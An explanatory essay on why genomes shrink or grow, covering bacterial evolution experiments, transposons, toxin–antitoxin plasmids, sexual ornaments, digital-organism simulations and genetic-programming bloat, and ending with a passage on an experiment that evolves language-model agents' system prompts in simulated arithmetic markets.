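Most of these experiments lasted less than about a year. Holmes, Woodard and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution for enhanced extracellular electron transfer in Geobacter sulfurreducens*, report one that ran for 17 years. *Geobacter sulfurreducens* gets energy by breaking down compounds such as acetate and passing the electrons to something outside the cell. The team grew a strain called KN400 on a graphite electrode with a constant supply of acetate and sequenced five of its descendants.

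The descendants' genomes were only 0.32% shorter than KN400's, a loss of about 12,000 base pairs, and had no obvious large deletions. Each had 115 to 122 single-base changes. About one in seven of the changes likely to affect a gene's function probably disabled the gene. Mutations had accumulated in genes that seem unnecessary on an electrode, including two for the flagellum and two for a hydrogen-related enzyme that was already broken. The genes for the main route by which electrons reach the electrode were intact. The descendants also grew 1.8 times as fast as KN400 on iron oxide, another material that accepts electrons.

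Holmes and colleagues call this streamlining, but they also attribute many of the mutations to relaxed selection and drift. Drift seems the safer explanation for most of the damaged genes. The *dN*/*dS* ratio was about 0.75, fairly close to the 1 expected for neutral changes, and the team didn't rebuild any of the mutations in KN400 to see whether they helped. All five descendants also came from a single successful sublineage, so they count as one result. The increase in growth rate is better evidence of adaptation, although the team isolated the descendants in a medium containing iron oxide, which may have favoured cells that grow well on it.

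Constant conditions don't always lead to rapid genome reduction. *Methylobacterium* lost up to a tenth of its genome in 1,500 generations, while *Geobacter* lost almost nothing in 17 years.

### Where the benefit comes from

Losing a gene can help a cell by saving resources or by ending a harmful activity. Comparing each measured benefit with the saving from copying less DNA helps narrow down the cause. The estimates below use the earlier figures for a cell about the size of *E. coli*, where each base pair takes 100 ATP out of a budget of 30 billion.

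| Deletion | Base pairs removed | Expected gain from copying less DNA | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of *fliG* in *Salmonella* | 54 | 0.00001% | 3.2% |
| Six genes in *Salmonella* | 5,200 | 0.001% | 4.7% |
| Ribose genes in *E. coli* | 1,600 to 7,000 | 0.0004% to 0.002% | 1% to 2% |
| Largest engineered deletion in *Methylobacterium* | about 600,000 | 0.14% | up to 15% |

In every row, copying less DNA explains about 1% of the benefit or much less. Making less protein saves more, but when Koskiniemi and colleagues estimated this saving for each beneficial deletion in *Salmonella*, the cells always gained more than it could explain. The *fliG* mutant probably gained by stopping an activity, running its flagella. The bacteria that stopped making nutrients probably gained partly in the same way.

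In other cases, the gene's activity itself seems to be harmful. Koskiniemi and colleagues mention *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery and can become more virulent when it loses the gene *cadA*. But nobody can yet say how often each explanation applies, because the larger beneficial deletions remove many genes at once, and in most cases researchers haven't traced the benefit to any one of them.

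These experiments are also too insensitive to rule out a small benefit from shorter DNA. The competitions in *Salmonella* could detect differences of about 0.3% per generation. An *E. coli*-sized cell would have to lose about 1.3 million base pairs, more than a quarter of the *E. coli* genome, to gain that much from copying less DNA. The team that removed up to 20% of the genome therefore had little chance of seeing the benefit it looked for, and its conclusion about small genomes in general goes too far. In a natural population with an *Ne* of 17 million, selection can act on differences about 50,000 times smaller than 0.3%.

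A fairer test would use a much smaller cell, such as the SAR11 bacterium *Pelagibacter ubique*. By the same arithmetic, about 13,000 base pairs should be enough to change its growth by 0.3%. It has hardly any spare DNA to delete, so researchers would have to add 13,000 unused base pairs and see whether the cells grow more slowly.

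## Lineages that accumulate costly DNA and costly traits

In the laboratory, some bacteria lost almost a tenth of their genome in 1,500 generations. The genomes of many plants and animals have grown instead. The largest known genome belongs to *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a fork fern from New Caledonia. *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes* (Fernández, Amice and colleagues, 2024) reports its size as 160 billion base pairs, about 50 times the human genome and more than 100,000 times that of *Pelagibacter ubique*.

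Schartl, Woltering and colleagues (2024), in *The genomes of all lungfish inform on genome expansion and tetrapod evolution*, found that the South American lungfish genome has about 91 billion base pairs, and that 18 of its 19 chromosomes are each longer than the whole human genome. The lungfish has only 19,777 protein-coding genes, about as many as a human, so its extra DNA doesn't consist of extra genes.

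DNA that burdens an organism could persist because the burden is too small for selection to act on, because the DNA copies or protects itself, or because some benefit offsets the burden.

### Costs too small for selection to remove

Lynch and Conery (2003), in *The Origins of Genome Complexity*, proposed that large genomes are mostly a side effect of large bodies. Bigger organisms have smaller populations, so drift is stronger and slightly harmful DNA can accumulate. From the diversity at silent sites, they estimated an *Ne* above 100 million for most bacteria, 100,000 to 1 million for invertebrates and 10,000 to 100,000 for vertebrates. (The later measurement of 17 million for *Prochlorococcus* is well below their bacterial figure.)

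The idea can be checked numerically with introns, which make a gene easier to break. By one estimate, an intron adds at least 10 and perhaps 30 positions where a mutation could break the gene, so its disadvantage *s* is at least 10 to 30 times the mutation rate per base, *u*. If *Ne* is the effective population size, selection should keep new introns out when *Ne* × *s* is above 1, or when *Ne* × *u* is above roughly 0.03 to 0.1.

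In the data, introns were very rare in genomes shorter than about 10 million base pairs. Lynch and Conery calculated that this corresponds to an *Ne* × *u* of about 0.015. The theory would match this figure only if an intron had about 67 vulnerable positions. Insertions and deletions can also ruin an intron, which explains some of the discrepancy, so the agreement is rough but not bad for a calculation of this kind.

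Lynch and Conery found similar thresholds for transposons. Every species with a genome above about 100 million base pairs had all three main classes, while the smallest genomes had none. Genes also seemed to accumulate passively. Duplicate genes arose at about the same rate in animals as in single-celled eukaryotes, but animals lost them less than half as fast. Lynch and Conery suggest that in a small population, each copy can lose a different part of the original gene's function through drift. The organism then needs both copies, although it is no better off than when it had one.

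Across 30 species, from bacteria to mammals, genome size accounted for 66% of the variation in *Ne* × *u*. Species with genomes ten times as long had, on average, an *Ne* × *u* about 3.5 times smaller.

Experiments on fruit flies measure the effect of small population size more directly. Researchers in Vienna kept about 200 lines of *Drosophila simulans*, each descended from one wild female. Some carried the P-element, a transposon of about 3,000 base pairs. The average number of copies per set of chromosomes rose from 0.86 to 6.92 in about four years, according to *Purifying selection shapes the dynamics of P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans populations* (Langmüller, Haller and colleagues, 2025). Many of the new insertions were harmful, but selection had little effect on them in such small lines. When the researchers mixed the lines into large populations, they detected strong selection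 against the insertions after only ten generations (Langmüller, Nolte and colleagues, 2023, *The genomic distribution of transposable elements*).

### Does population size predict genome size?

The flies show that harmful DNA can build up in a small population within a few years. Whether this explains the differences between ferns, lungfish and insects is much less certain.

Related species resemble one another, so they aren't independent evidence that two traits are linked. Mammals have large genomes and small populations, while insects tend to have the reverse. If each group inherited its genome size from a common ancestor, a sample of 50 mammals and 50 insects provides closer to two pieces of evidence than 100. Biologists correct for this by using the family tree to test whether genome size and population size changed together as lineages split.

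Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, used directly measured mutation rates to estimate *Ne* for 120 species, from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*. Among the animals and plants with known genome sizes, *Ne* accounted for 53% of the variation in genome size before correcting for shared ancestry and 2% afterward, which was not statistically significant. The link had also disappeared in an earlier reanalysis of Lynch and Conery's data that corrected for shared ancestry.

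After accounting for whether a species reproduces sexually, Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that selection was less effective in species with small *Ne*. This premise of the theory therefore seems to hold, but the predicted effect on genome size is missing.

One possible reason is that, as with *Prochlorococcus*, an *Ne* estimated from diversity reflects only the fairly recent past, while genomes grow over many millions of years. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* partly avoids this problem by using *dN*/*dS*, which reflects selection over a longer period. In 807 animal species, *dN*/*dS* accounted for 28% of the variation in genome size before the correction and about 0.1% after it, while transposon content still accounted for 42%. In mammals, some analyses even found fewer transposons where selection was weaker.

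The same paper cites studies of fruit flies, isopods and killifish that did find larger genomes in smaller populations. These studies compared close relatives, and the paper suggests that drift lets transposons accumulate in the short term but that the effect fades over longer periods. That explanation fits the evidence reasonably well. Selection can also be weak for reasons other than a small population. *Relaxed purifying selection in autopolyploids drives transposable element over-accumulation* (Baduel, Quadrana and colleagues, 2019) found that *Arabidopsis arenosa* plants with a doubled set of chromosomes had accumulated extra transposons mainly because selection against the transposons had weakened.

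Whether a lineage evolves a giant genome probably depends more on how well it controls its transposons and how fast it deletes DNA than on how effective selection is. Over the past 100 million years, the South American lungfish has added about one human genome's worth of DNA every 10 million years. Schartl and colleagues link this growth to a reduction in the small RNAs and proteins that normally suppress transposons, and some of the lungfish's transposons are still active. In salamanders, which also have enormous genomes, *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* found that selection was about equally effective in species with large and small genomes.

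Lynch and Conery predicted that free-living bacteria with a small enough long-term *Ne* would show many of the same changes as eukaryotes. But if Zhang and colleagues are right about the ancient crash in *Prochlorococcus*, its genome shrank instead, as expected from deletion bias.

### DNA that copies itself

A transposon can spread even when selection is strong enough to act against it, because the number of copies can increase within a single animal. Some kinds are copied into RNA and then back into DNA at a new place. Others, including the P-element, cut themselves out and move, and the cell often repairs the gap by copying the sequence back in from a matching chromosome.

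Sex helps transposons spread even when they harm their hosts. A fly passes an ordinary gene on one of its paired chromosomes to half of its offspring on average. A transposon that has inserted itself into several chromosomes reaches more than half, including offspring whose other parent had none. In a lineage that never exchanged DNA, each copy would stay with the descendants of the animal it harmed.

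The P-element entered *Drosophila melanogaster* from another fly species and spread through its populations between the 1950s and 1980s. It then crossed into *D. simulans*, where it spread worldwide between about 2006 and 2014. Langmüller, Haller and colleagues followed the invasion in large laboratory populations. In the three populations that began with an average of 0.86 copies per set of chromosomes, the number rose to about 15 in around 20 generations, roughly 15% per generation.

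Researchers estimated the harm by simulating the invasion under many different assumptions and finding those that best matched the measured copy numbers. In the best match, 73% of new insertions were harmful. These lowered fitness by an average of 5.6% in flies with the insertion on both chromosomes, and by half as much in flies with it on only one. The P-element therefore multiplied several times faster than selection could remove it. Fifteen copies add only about 45,000 base pairs, which take the fly almost no resources to store, so nearly all the harm must come from what the insertions disrupt or do.

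The estimate depends on the model, which assumes that no insertion is beneficial. Certain regions of the fly genome produce small RNAs that silence transposons, and the model also assumes that once a P-element lands in one of these regions, every copy in that fly stops moving. Populations that started with about seven copies also levelled off at around 15, as one would expect if such a defence ends the invasion.

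### Genes that poison cells without them

Other genes persist by harming cells that lose them. Many are on plasmids, small DNA molecules that bacteria carry separately from the main chromosome. When a cell divides, one daughter may receive no copy of the plasmid. If carrying the plasmid slows growth, that daughter's descendants should eventually replace the cells that still have it.

A toxin–antitoxin system prevents this with a pair of genes, one that makes a toxin and one that makes an antitoxin that blocks it. The toxin lasts longer in the cell than the antitoxin. While the plasmid is present, the cell keeps replacing both and is unharmed. A daughter cell without the plasmid can't make more antitoxin, so its supply runs out while some toxin remains.

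In *The combination of active partitioning and toxin-antitoxin systems is most advantageous*, Effe, Santer and colleagues (2025) measured how much toxin–antitoxin genes help a plasmid. They started with a plasmid that *E. coli* lost at a rate of about 7% to 8% each time the team moved the culture to fresh medium. Adding the *hok*/*sok* toxin–antitoxin genes made it about as stable as a plasmid that cells rarely lose. The team then put pairs of rival plasmids into the same cells and grew them without antibiotics. The plasmid with the toxin–antitoxin genes beat the unstable plasmid. A version that lowered the host's fitness by 6% also won, but its rival lowered fitness by about as much. Plasmids did best when they also had genes that move copies into both daughter cells.

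Biologists disagree about whether the toxin usually kills. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argues that the early experiments showed little sign of cell death at natural toxin levels. *Plasmid co-infection* notes that the toxin's effect generally seems to be reversible. More recently, *Beyond plasmid addiction* (Mendoza-Guido and Rojas-Jimenez, 2025) cites direct observations of individual cells dying after they lost a plasmid. The plasmid can benefit even if the toxin only stops growth, because a daughter cell that isn't growing can't outcompete the cells that still carry the plasmid.

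Mendoza-Guido and Rojas-Jimenez also describe evidence that some of these systems mainly help plasmids outcompete other plasmids. If a cell contains two plasmids and loses the one with the toxin genes, the toxin harms the cell and the remaining plasmid with it. Animals have similar genes. *Divergent C. elegans toxin alleles are suppressed by distinct mechanisms* reports that in *Caenorhabditis* worms, these genes kill individuals that don't inherit them.

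### Ornaments that repay their cost

A costly trait can also persist because it increases reproduction overall. Examples include large bacterial genomes that let a cell live in varied conditions, and sexual ornaments. Suppose a long tail lowers a male bird's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 40%, but raises survivors' average number of offspring from four to six. The expected number of offspring per male rises from 2 to 2.4, so selection favours the tail.

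In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed that females could come to prefer long tails through a process now called runaway selection. At first, slightly longer tails might help males survive, and some females might prefer them. The offspring of these females and longer-tailed males tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference, so the two sets of genes become associated. When long-tailed males get more matings, the preference spreads along with the tail. As the preference becomes more common, long-tailed males get even more matings, and tails grow past the length that is best for survival. The process stops when the losses in survival cancel the gains in mating.

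Russell Lande showed mathematically in 1981 that mate choice can drive the evolution of extreme ornaments. In simple versions of the model, however, even a small disadvantage to being choosy, such as time spent searching for a mate, can prevent these ornaments from lasting.

Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that females benefit from the preference because the ornament is a handicap. A male that survives with a long tail must be in good condition, so the tail is a reliable sign of quality. Many biologists doubted this until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version of the argument in 1990. In Grafen's model, a male's fitness depends on the size of his ornament, his true quality and the quality that females infer from the ornament. The crucial condition is that enlarging the ornament harms a better male less, relative to what he gains from impressing females.

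Suppose a longer tail brings any surviving male 10% more offspring, but reduces survival by 5% for a strong male and 20% for a weak one. The longer tail then multiplies the strong male's expected offspring by 1.10 × 0.95, or about 1.05, and the weak male's by 1.10 × 0.80, or 0.88. Only the strong male does better with the longer tail, so females can rely on it as a sign of strength.

The main objection is that this result doesn't support Zahavi's original claim. Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that signals are honest because males face different trade-offs, not because the signals are wasteful. In the example, if the tail reduced every male's survival by 5%, it would be just as wasteful for strong males, but weak males would grow it too and females would learn nothing from it. In other models, an honest signal doesn't have to reduce an honest male's fitness, as long as a weak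 male would lose fitness by faking it. The objection seems right, so a large measured loss of fitness is not enough to show that an ornament is honest.

Researchers can more easily test whether an ornament's benefits outweigh its harms. In an experiment published in 2005, Sarah Pryke and Staffan Andersson altered the tails of wild red-collared widowbirds, an African species in which breeding males have very long tails. Males with longer tails attracted more females but lost physical condition.

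Male guppies have bright spots, which females in many populations prefer but which also make the males easier for predators to see. In an experiment published in 1980, John Endler followed this trade-off over several generations in ten greenhouse ponds stocked with guppies of mixed ancestry. He added a dangerous predator, the pike cichlid, to four ponds and a much weaker predator to another four, and left two without predators. Over the next 14 months, males evolved fewer spots in the ponds with pike cichlids and more spots in the others. Endler also moved guppies from a Trinidadian stream with pike cichlids to one without them, and their descendants became more colourful within two years. The increase in colour where predators were weak or absent is indirect evidence that bright colours help males mate, since Endler didn't count each male's matings. Neither experiment shows whether the females'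 preference evolved through Fisher's process or Zahavi's.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing the content, changing the population size or changing the environment.

| Why the content persists | Remove it | Enlarge the population | Change the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost is too small for selection | The gain is usually too small to measure | Selection slowly starts to remove it | Little changes unless the cost rises |
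| It copies or protects itself | The host gains, unless a toxin stays behind | It can still spread | It persists wherever it can still copy or protect itself |
| Something repays the cost | Total reproduction falls, even if survival improves | Selection keeps it | It declines if the benefit disappears or the cost rises enough |

Removing a trait or a piece of DNA to test whether it is useful can mislead researchers if they measure the wrong thing. A widowbird with a shortened tail may stay in better condition, so the tail can look like pure waste unless researchers also count nests. Toxin–antitoxin genes can have the opposite effect, making a plasmid look useful because a cell that loses it is harmed by the leftover toxin. Researchers would need to supply the antitoxin separately until the toxin had gone, then see whether the cell grows better without the plasmid.

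Changing the population size works well when the harm is large, as with the fly insertions. When the harm is one part in a million, selection would need on the order of a million generations, so biologists have to compare species instead and account for their shared ancestry.

Changing the environment is most useful for testing ornaments, as the guppies show. The equivalent test for a transposon is to change how it is inherited. If a harmful transposon persists only by copying itself into new hosts, it should decline in a large population that stops exchanging DNA.

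More than one explanation can apply to the same DNA. The P-element multiplied by copying itself, and harmful copies built up because the fly lines were small. The explanation can also change over time. Many introns may have spread through drift, but some species now use them to make several proteins from one gene. Some toxin–antitoxin systems now protect bacteria against viruses. So these tests show why the DNA persists today, which may differ from why it first accumulated.

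## Simulated replicators: when programs shrink and when they grow

In a computer simulation, researchers can enlarge a population and run it for a million generations to see whether its genome shrinks, which nobody can do with a wild population. They can also set the mutation rate and how much a longer genome slows down the organism carrying it.

### Aevol: shrinking when DNA is free

Aevol simulates organisms somewhat like bacteria, each with a circular genome of 0s and 1s. It decodes the genome roughly as a cell does. Marker sequences show where genes start and stop, and each gene specifies a triangular curve. An organism's curves add up to a single shape, and organisms whose shape is closer to a target leave more offspring. Copying extra DNA takes no energy or time in the model, so storing useless DNA does not itself put an organism at a disadvantage.

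Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024), in *Genome Streamlining*, used Aevol to test how population size and mutation rate affect genome size. They began with five founder lines, each evolved for 10 million generations in a population of 1,024. The founders' genomes averaged about 14,000 base pairs, of which 69% was coding sequence. The team started ten populations from each founder under each new set of conditions and let them evolve for 2 million generations.

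| Change from the founders' conditions | Coding sequence | Noncoding sequence | Final coding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 4 times as large | Almost unchanged | Much less | About 80% |
| Population 16 times as large | Almost unchanged | Much less | About 88% |
| Mutation rate 4 times as high | Less | Much less | About 80% |
| Mutation rate 16 times as high | Less | Much less | About 88% |
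| Population one-sixteenth as large | Slightly less | Much more | Far below 69% |

The coding share depended almost entirely on the product of population size and mutation rate, but total length did not. With a quarter of the population and four times the mutation rate, genomes ended up about 13,800 base pairs long. With a sixteenth of the population and 16 times the mutation rate, they shrank to about 7,600, although the coding share was nearly the same.

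Aevol puts no direct penalty on extra DNA, so Luiselli and colleagues attribute the advantage of shorter genomes to more reliable copying. Mutations occur at a fixed rate per base pair, so a longer genome has more of them each time it is copied. A small mutation in useless DNA does no harm, but a large deletion or rearrangement that starts there can extend into the genes. In the team's measurements, these large changes accounted for the differences in reliability between populations.

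Suppose two lineages are equally well adapted, but 92% of the first lineage's offspring escape harmful mutations, compared with 93% of the second's. If damaged offspring leave no lasting descendants, the second lineage grows about 1.1% faster per generation, which is its selective advantage, *s*. Using the population size as *Ne*, *Ne* times *s* is about 11 in a population of 1,024, so selection can favour the more reliable lineage. In a population of 64 it is 0.7, and drift largely decides the outcome. This is why useless DNA builds up in small populations and disappears from large ones. Large populations keep their useful genes because selection for matching the target is also stronger in them.

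Raising the mutation rate has a more drastic effect. At the original rate, 92% of offspring were as fit as their parent. Quadrupling the rate immediately lowered this share to 71%, and a sixteenfold increase lowered it to 26%. (These are close to 0.92⁴ and 0.92¹⁶, as expected if each copy has to avoid 4 or 16 times as many mutations.) At 26%, organisms could no longer reliably pass on their fitness. The surviving lineages were those that quickly lost DNA, including useful genes, and their fitness fell sharply before it began to recover.

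The team also tested biased mutation. Founders with twice as many large deletions as duplications had genomes of about 11,600 base pairs, and those with the opposite bias had about 16,400. Larger populations still lost noncoding DNA in both cases. Smaller populations gained it even with the deletion bias, which fits poorly with the usual explanation of *Buchnera*'s small genome. However, a deletion bias stronger than two to one might have shrunk the simulated genomes.

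Luiselli and colleagues compare their large simulated populations to streamlined ocean bacteria. They suggest that *Buchnera* more closely resembles populations in which the mutation rate rose and the population shrank by similar proportions. CHUG, a branch of Roseobacter, shows the same combination. Wang and colleagues attributed its small genome to drift, but the Aevol results suggest that selection for reliable copying could also have contributed.

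Selection can also fail to remove complexity that lowers fitness. In *The complexity ratchet* (Liard, Parsons and colleagues, 2020), Aevol organisms were given a target that a single gene could match, but in most of the 300 runs they evolved several genes with different functions. In an earlier version of the work (Liard et al., 2018), these complex organisms were typically 10 to 100 times less fit than simple ones, yet they almost never became simple again. Liard and colleagues think this is because mutations that would have led to the simple solution early on became harmful once other genes had evolved. Raising the mutation rate often did make the complex organisms simple, because they could no longer copy so much coding DNA reliably.

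### Tierra: setting the price of length

Tierra, created by the ecologist Thomas Ray, lets the experimenter directly penalize programs for their length. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of computer memory in which short programs copied themselves and competed for processor time and space. When the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, usually starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Random changes to the programs' instructions introduced variation.

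The first program had 80 instructions and did nothing except copy itself. After its first copy, each further one took 813 steps, or about ten for every instruction copied. A program half as long should need about half as many steps, but whether this helps depends on how the system shares out processor time. Ray made each program's turn proportional to its length, *L*, raised to a power *p*. The rate of reproduction is therefore roughly proportional to

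*L*^*p* / *L* = *L*^(*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0, all programs get equal time, so one with 40 instructions reproduces twice as often as one with 80. If *p* is 1, length makes no difference. If *p* is greater than 1, longer programs have the advantage.

When Ray favoured short programs, several kinds evolved:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
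| Parasite | 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes over processing that social neighbours pass to each other |

A single changed bit could produce the parasite by turning a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The program then copied only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copying routine. Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other but lets them run each other's code, so the parasite could reproduce by using the copying routine of a complete program nearby. When these hosts became scarce, the parasites died off and the hosts recovered. As with the viral RNA in Mills and colleagues' experiment, a shorter replicator did well because its surroundings supplied what it had lost.

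The smallest program had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. Being shorter would make it only about 3.6 times as fast, so it must also have copied itself more efficiently.

With *p* set to 1, programs stayed at around 80 to 90 instructions for a long time and then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. When Ray favoured long programs, their length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, but one run produced programs longer than 23,000 instructions.

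Two communities died out soon after their most common programs grew to 700 to 1,400 instructions. Ray suggests that the programs had become too long to copy accurately, because the mutation rate per instruction had stayed the same. Copying usually changed one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. A program with 80 instructions copied itself without error more than 90% of the time, while one with 1,000 averaged 0.4 to 1 errors per copy. Unreliable copying can limit program length even when longer programs are at no disadvantage in processor time.

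### Avida: paying for extra functions

The physicist Christoph Adami developed Avida after seeing Ray's work, according to *Digital Evolution*. Avida's programs also copy themselves, but the experimenter can reward them for doing something else. Fitness is roughly

fitness ≈ merit / replication time

Merit determines a program's share of processor time. In a common setup, a program doubles its merit by performing a simple logical calculation on numbers the system provides, and multiplies it by 32 by performing the hardest one.

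Suppose a program with 20 instructions needs 10 more to perform a simple calculation and therefore takes 50% longer to reproduce. If the calculation is rewarded with double the processor time, the program's fitness rises by a third (2 / 1.5 = 1.33). Otherwise its fitness falls by a third (1 / 1.5 = 0.67), and selection should remove the extra instructions. The calculation spreads because the experimenter rewards it, even though it doesn't directly help the program copy itself. Customers might similarly reward an agent for making paperclips by ordering more copies of it.

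LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, started with a program of only 15 instructions and rewarded nine calculations. They evolved 100 populations of each size, from 10 to 10,000 programs, for 250,000 generations. Median program length rose to 35 instructions in the smallest populations and 36 in the largest, and it rose least in populations of about 50.

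In the populations of 10, genomes grew largely through slightly harmful insertions that spread by drift. Later mutations turned some of the extra instructions into rewarded calculations, and the surviving populations evolved a median of four such calculations. But 47 of the 100 populations died out because their long genomes accumulated too many harmful mutations. In the largest populations, genomes grew through insertions that were helpful from the start. Such insertions are rare, but a population of 10,000 produces many more mutations than a population of 10. These populations evolved a median of one rewarded calculation, and none died out.

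Drift led to growth only when insertions were common enough. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, the smallest populations lost their advantage, and larger populations tended to have longer genomes.

A large population makes selection more effective, but whether that shortens or lengthens a genome depends on which changes help. In Aevol, where large populations had the shortest genomes, the founders had already adapted for 10 million generations and had plenty of useless DNA to lose. The large Avida populations evolved longer genomes from an ancestor that had almost nothing to lose and could gain nine rewards.

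Code that earns a reward still has to be copied accurately. In *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016) held population size at 3,600 and found that at higher mutation rates, programs evolved to be shorter and performed fewer calculations. After 100,000 generations, they switched some populations from the lowest mutation rate to the highest, a fortyfold increase, and the long genomes began to shrink. When they made the opposite switch, short genomes grew.

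A changing environment can favor extra genes even when each one carries a penalty. *A Model of Genome Size Evolution for Prokaryotes* penalized simulated bacteria for every extra gene copy but let the copies adapt to different conditions. Genomes grew larger in more turbulent environments. Populations that had evolved in stable conditions kept fewer genes and were the most likely to go extinct.

### Bloat: growing when length protects

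In genetic programming, a computer evolves programs to solve a given problem. It scores each program, selects the better ones as parents, and often makes a child by replacing part of one parent with part of another (crossover). The programs don't copy themselves, so a longer program doesn't necessarily reproduce more slowly. Programs usually get much longer without getting much better, which researchers call bloat.

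In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) showed this growth in programs evolved to guide an artificial ant along a trail. Once evolution has found a good solution, most changes fail to improve it, and the search mainly finds other programs with the same score. Many more of these are long than short, because useless code can be added in so many ways. If length carries no penalty, the search is therefore likely to drift towards longer programs.

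Another explanation is that useless code protects the useful part. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017), each child received exactly one crossover, regardless of the child's length. If 500 instructions are useful, the chance that the crossover hits the useful part is about 50% in a program of 1,000 instructions and 0.5% in a program of 100,000. Langdon found that 90% of the children that did worse than their parents had a main parent that was shorter than average.

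Langdon let some populations evolve for 100,000 generations, and the largest programs had more than 100 million instructions. In one population of 500, the programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 instructions by generation 4,000, but only about 0.2% of the code in the largest could affect the output. Growth should lose its main cause once crossover damages fewer than about one child per generation, since selection then has almost nothing to remove. Langdon estimated that this happens at a length of roughly

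population size × length of the useful code

With a population of 500 and 497 useful instructions, the predicted limit on program length is about 250,000. Beyond that, length should wander up and down at random. In later runs with a population of 50, Langdon expected a limit of about 25,000. Programs grew far beyond that limit for a time but later shrank, and their median length over the whole experiment was about 42,500.

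*The Evolution of Size and Shape* tested protection as an explanation for bloat and found it incomplete. The paper attributes bloat mainly to the fact that long solutions outnumber short ones.

Useless code makes damage to the useful part of a program less likely in Langdon's experiment but more likely in Aevol, because mutation works differently in the two systems. In Langdon's experiment, each copy undergoes one change regardless of length, so adding useless code lowers the chance that the change hits the useful part. In Aevol, the number of mutations rises with length, and some mutations affect large regions.

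A penalty on length can stop or reverse bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes several ways to control bloat, including a size limit and a rule that prefers the shorter of two programs with equal scores. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves for two simple problems that preferring shorter programs leads evolution to remove redundant code. Software compares lengths exactly, so one extra instruction can decide between two equally good programs. In a natural population, drift would usually outweigh such a small difference. Researchers who evolve prompts for language models also have to decide whether to penalise length.

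### Applying the results to nature

A simulation can show that a cause is sufficient under certain rules, but not that those rules held when a real genome shrank. Gupta and colleagues reply to sceptics that digital organisms give reproducible results and that researchers can't obtain any result they want. That is true once the rules are fixed, but changing *p* in Tierra can reverse the advantage of being short, so researchers need measurements from real organisms to choose the rules.

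Aevol also leaves out causes that matter in nature, such as transposons. *Transposable elements promote the evolution of genome streamlining* describes a simulation that includes them, in which genomes first expanded as transposons multiplied and then shrank. When a transposon entered a cell with a streamlined genome, it killed the cell, which stopped the transposon from spreading among the cell's relatives.

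Aevol also differs from real bacteria in scale. Its largest population had 16,384 organisms, and its basic rate for each type of mutation was nearly 3,000 times the measured rate of single-base changes in *Prochlorococcus*. Luiselli and colleagues raised the mutation rate to compensate for the small populations and keep population size times mutation rate realistic. But total genome length in their results depended on the two separately, so the simulated lengths don't predict those of real bacteria.

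A rough calculation suggests that deleting unused DNA helps *Prochlorococcus* more by saving energy than by making copying more reliable. Suppose that large harmful mutations start in useless DNA as often as single-base changes do, about 3.5 times per 10 billion base pairs copied. Deleting 1,000 unused base pairs would then prevent harm in about 0.35 offspring per million, giving an *s* of 0.35 millionths. The earlier estimate of *s* from the energy saved by the same deletion was 2.3 millionths, nearly seven times as large. With an *Ne* of 17 million, selection could act on either benefit. The comparison could change considerably once researchers measure how often large harmful mutations occur.

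## Experiments with language-model agents under selection

Simulated programs usually shrink when extra length slows them down, and often grow when it doesn't. Researchers have now run similar experiments with agents built on language models. In many of these, the agents inherit a prompt in plain English, so anyone can read what selection has kept.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like a bacterial culture. It used 20 agents, all running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

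Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500. In the token market there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model doing the rewriting received any information about the payments.

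The two markets were about equally harsh at first. On average, agents lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in five rounds. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the accuracy market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents, which shows what rewriting does without selection. They ran each condition ten times.

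| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

In the neutral condition, answers tended to become longer and more accurate as the prompts changed. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117 for accuracy and 0.129 for tokens), but the model may well tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. This would be a mutation bias, like the deletion bias in bacteria. It could explain part of the improvement in the accuracy market, where final token use was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition. In the token market, selection favoured shorter answers and clearly outweighed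 any such bias.

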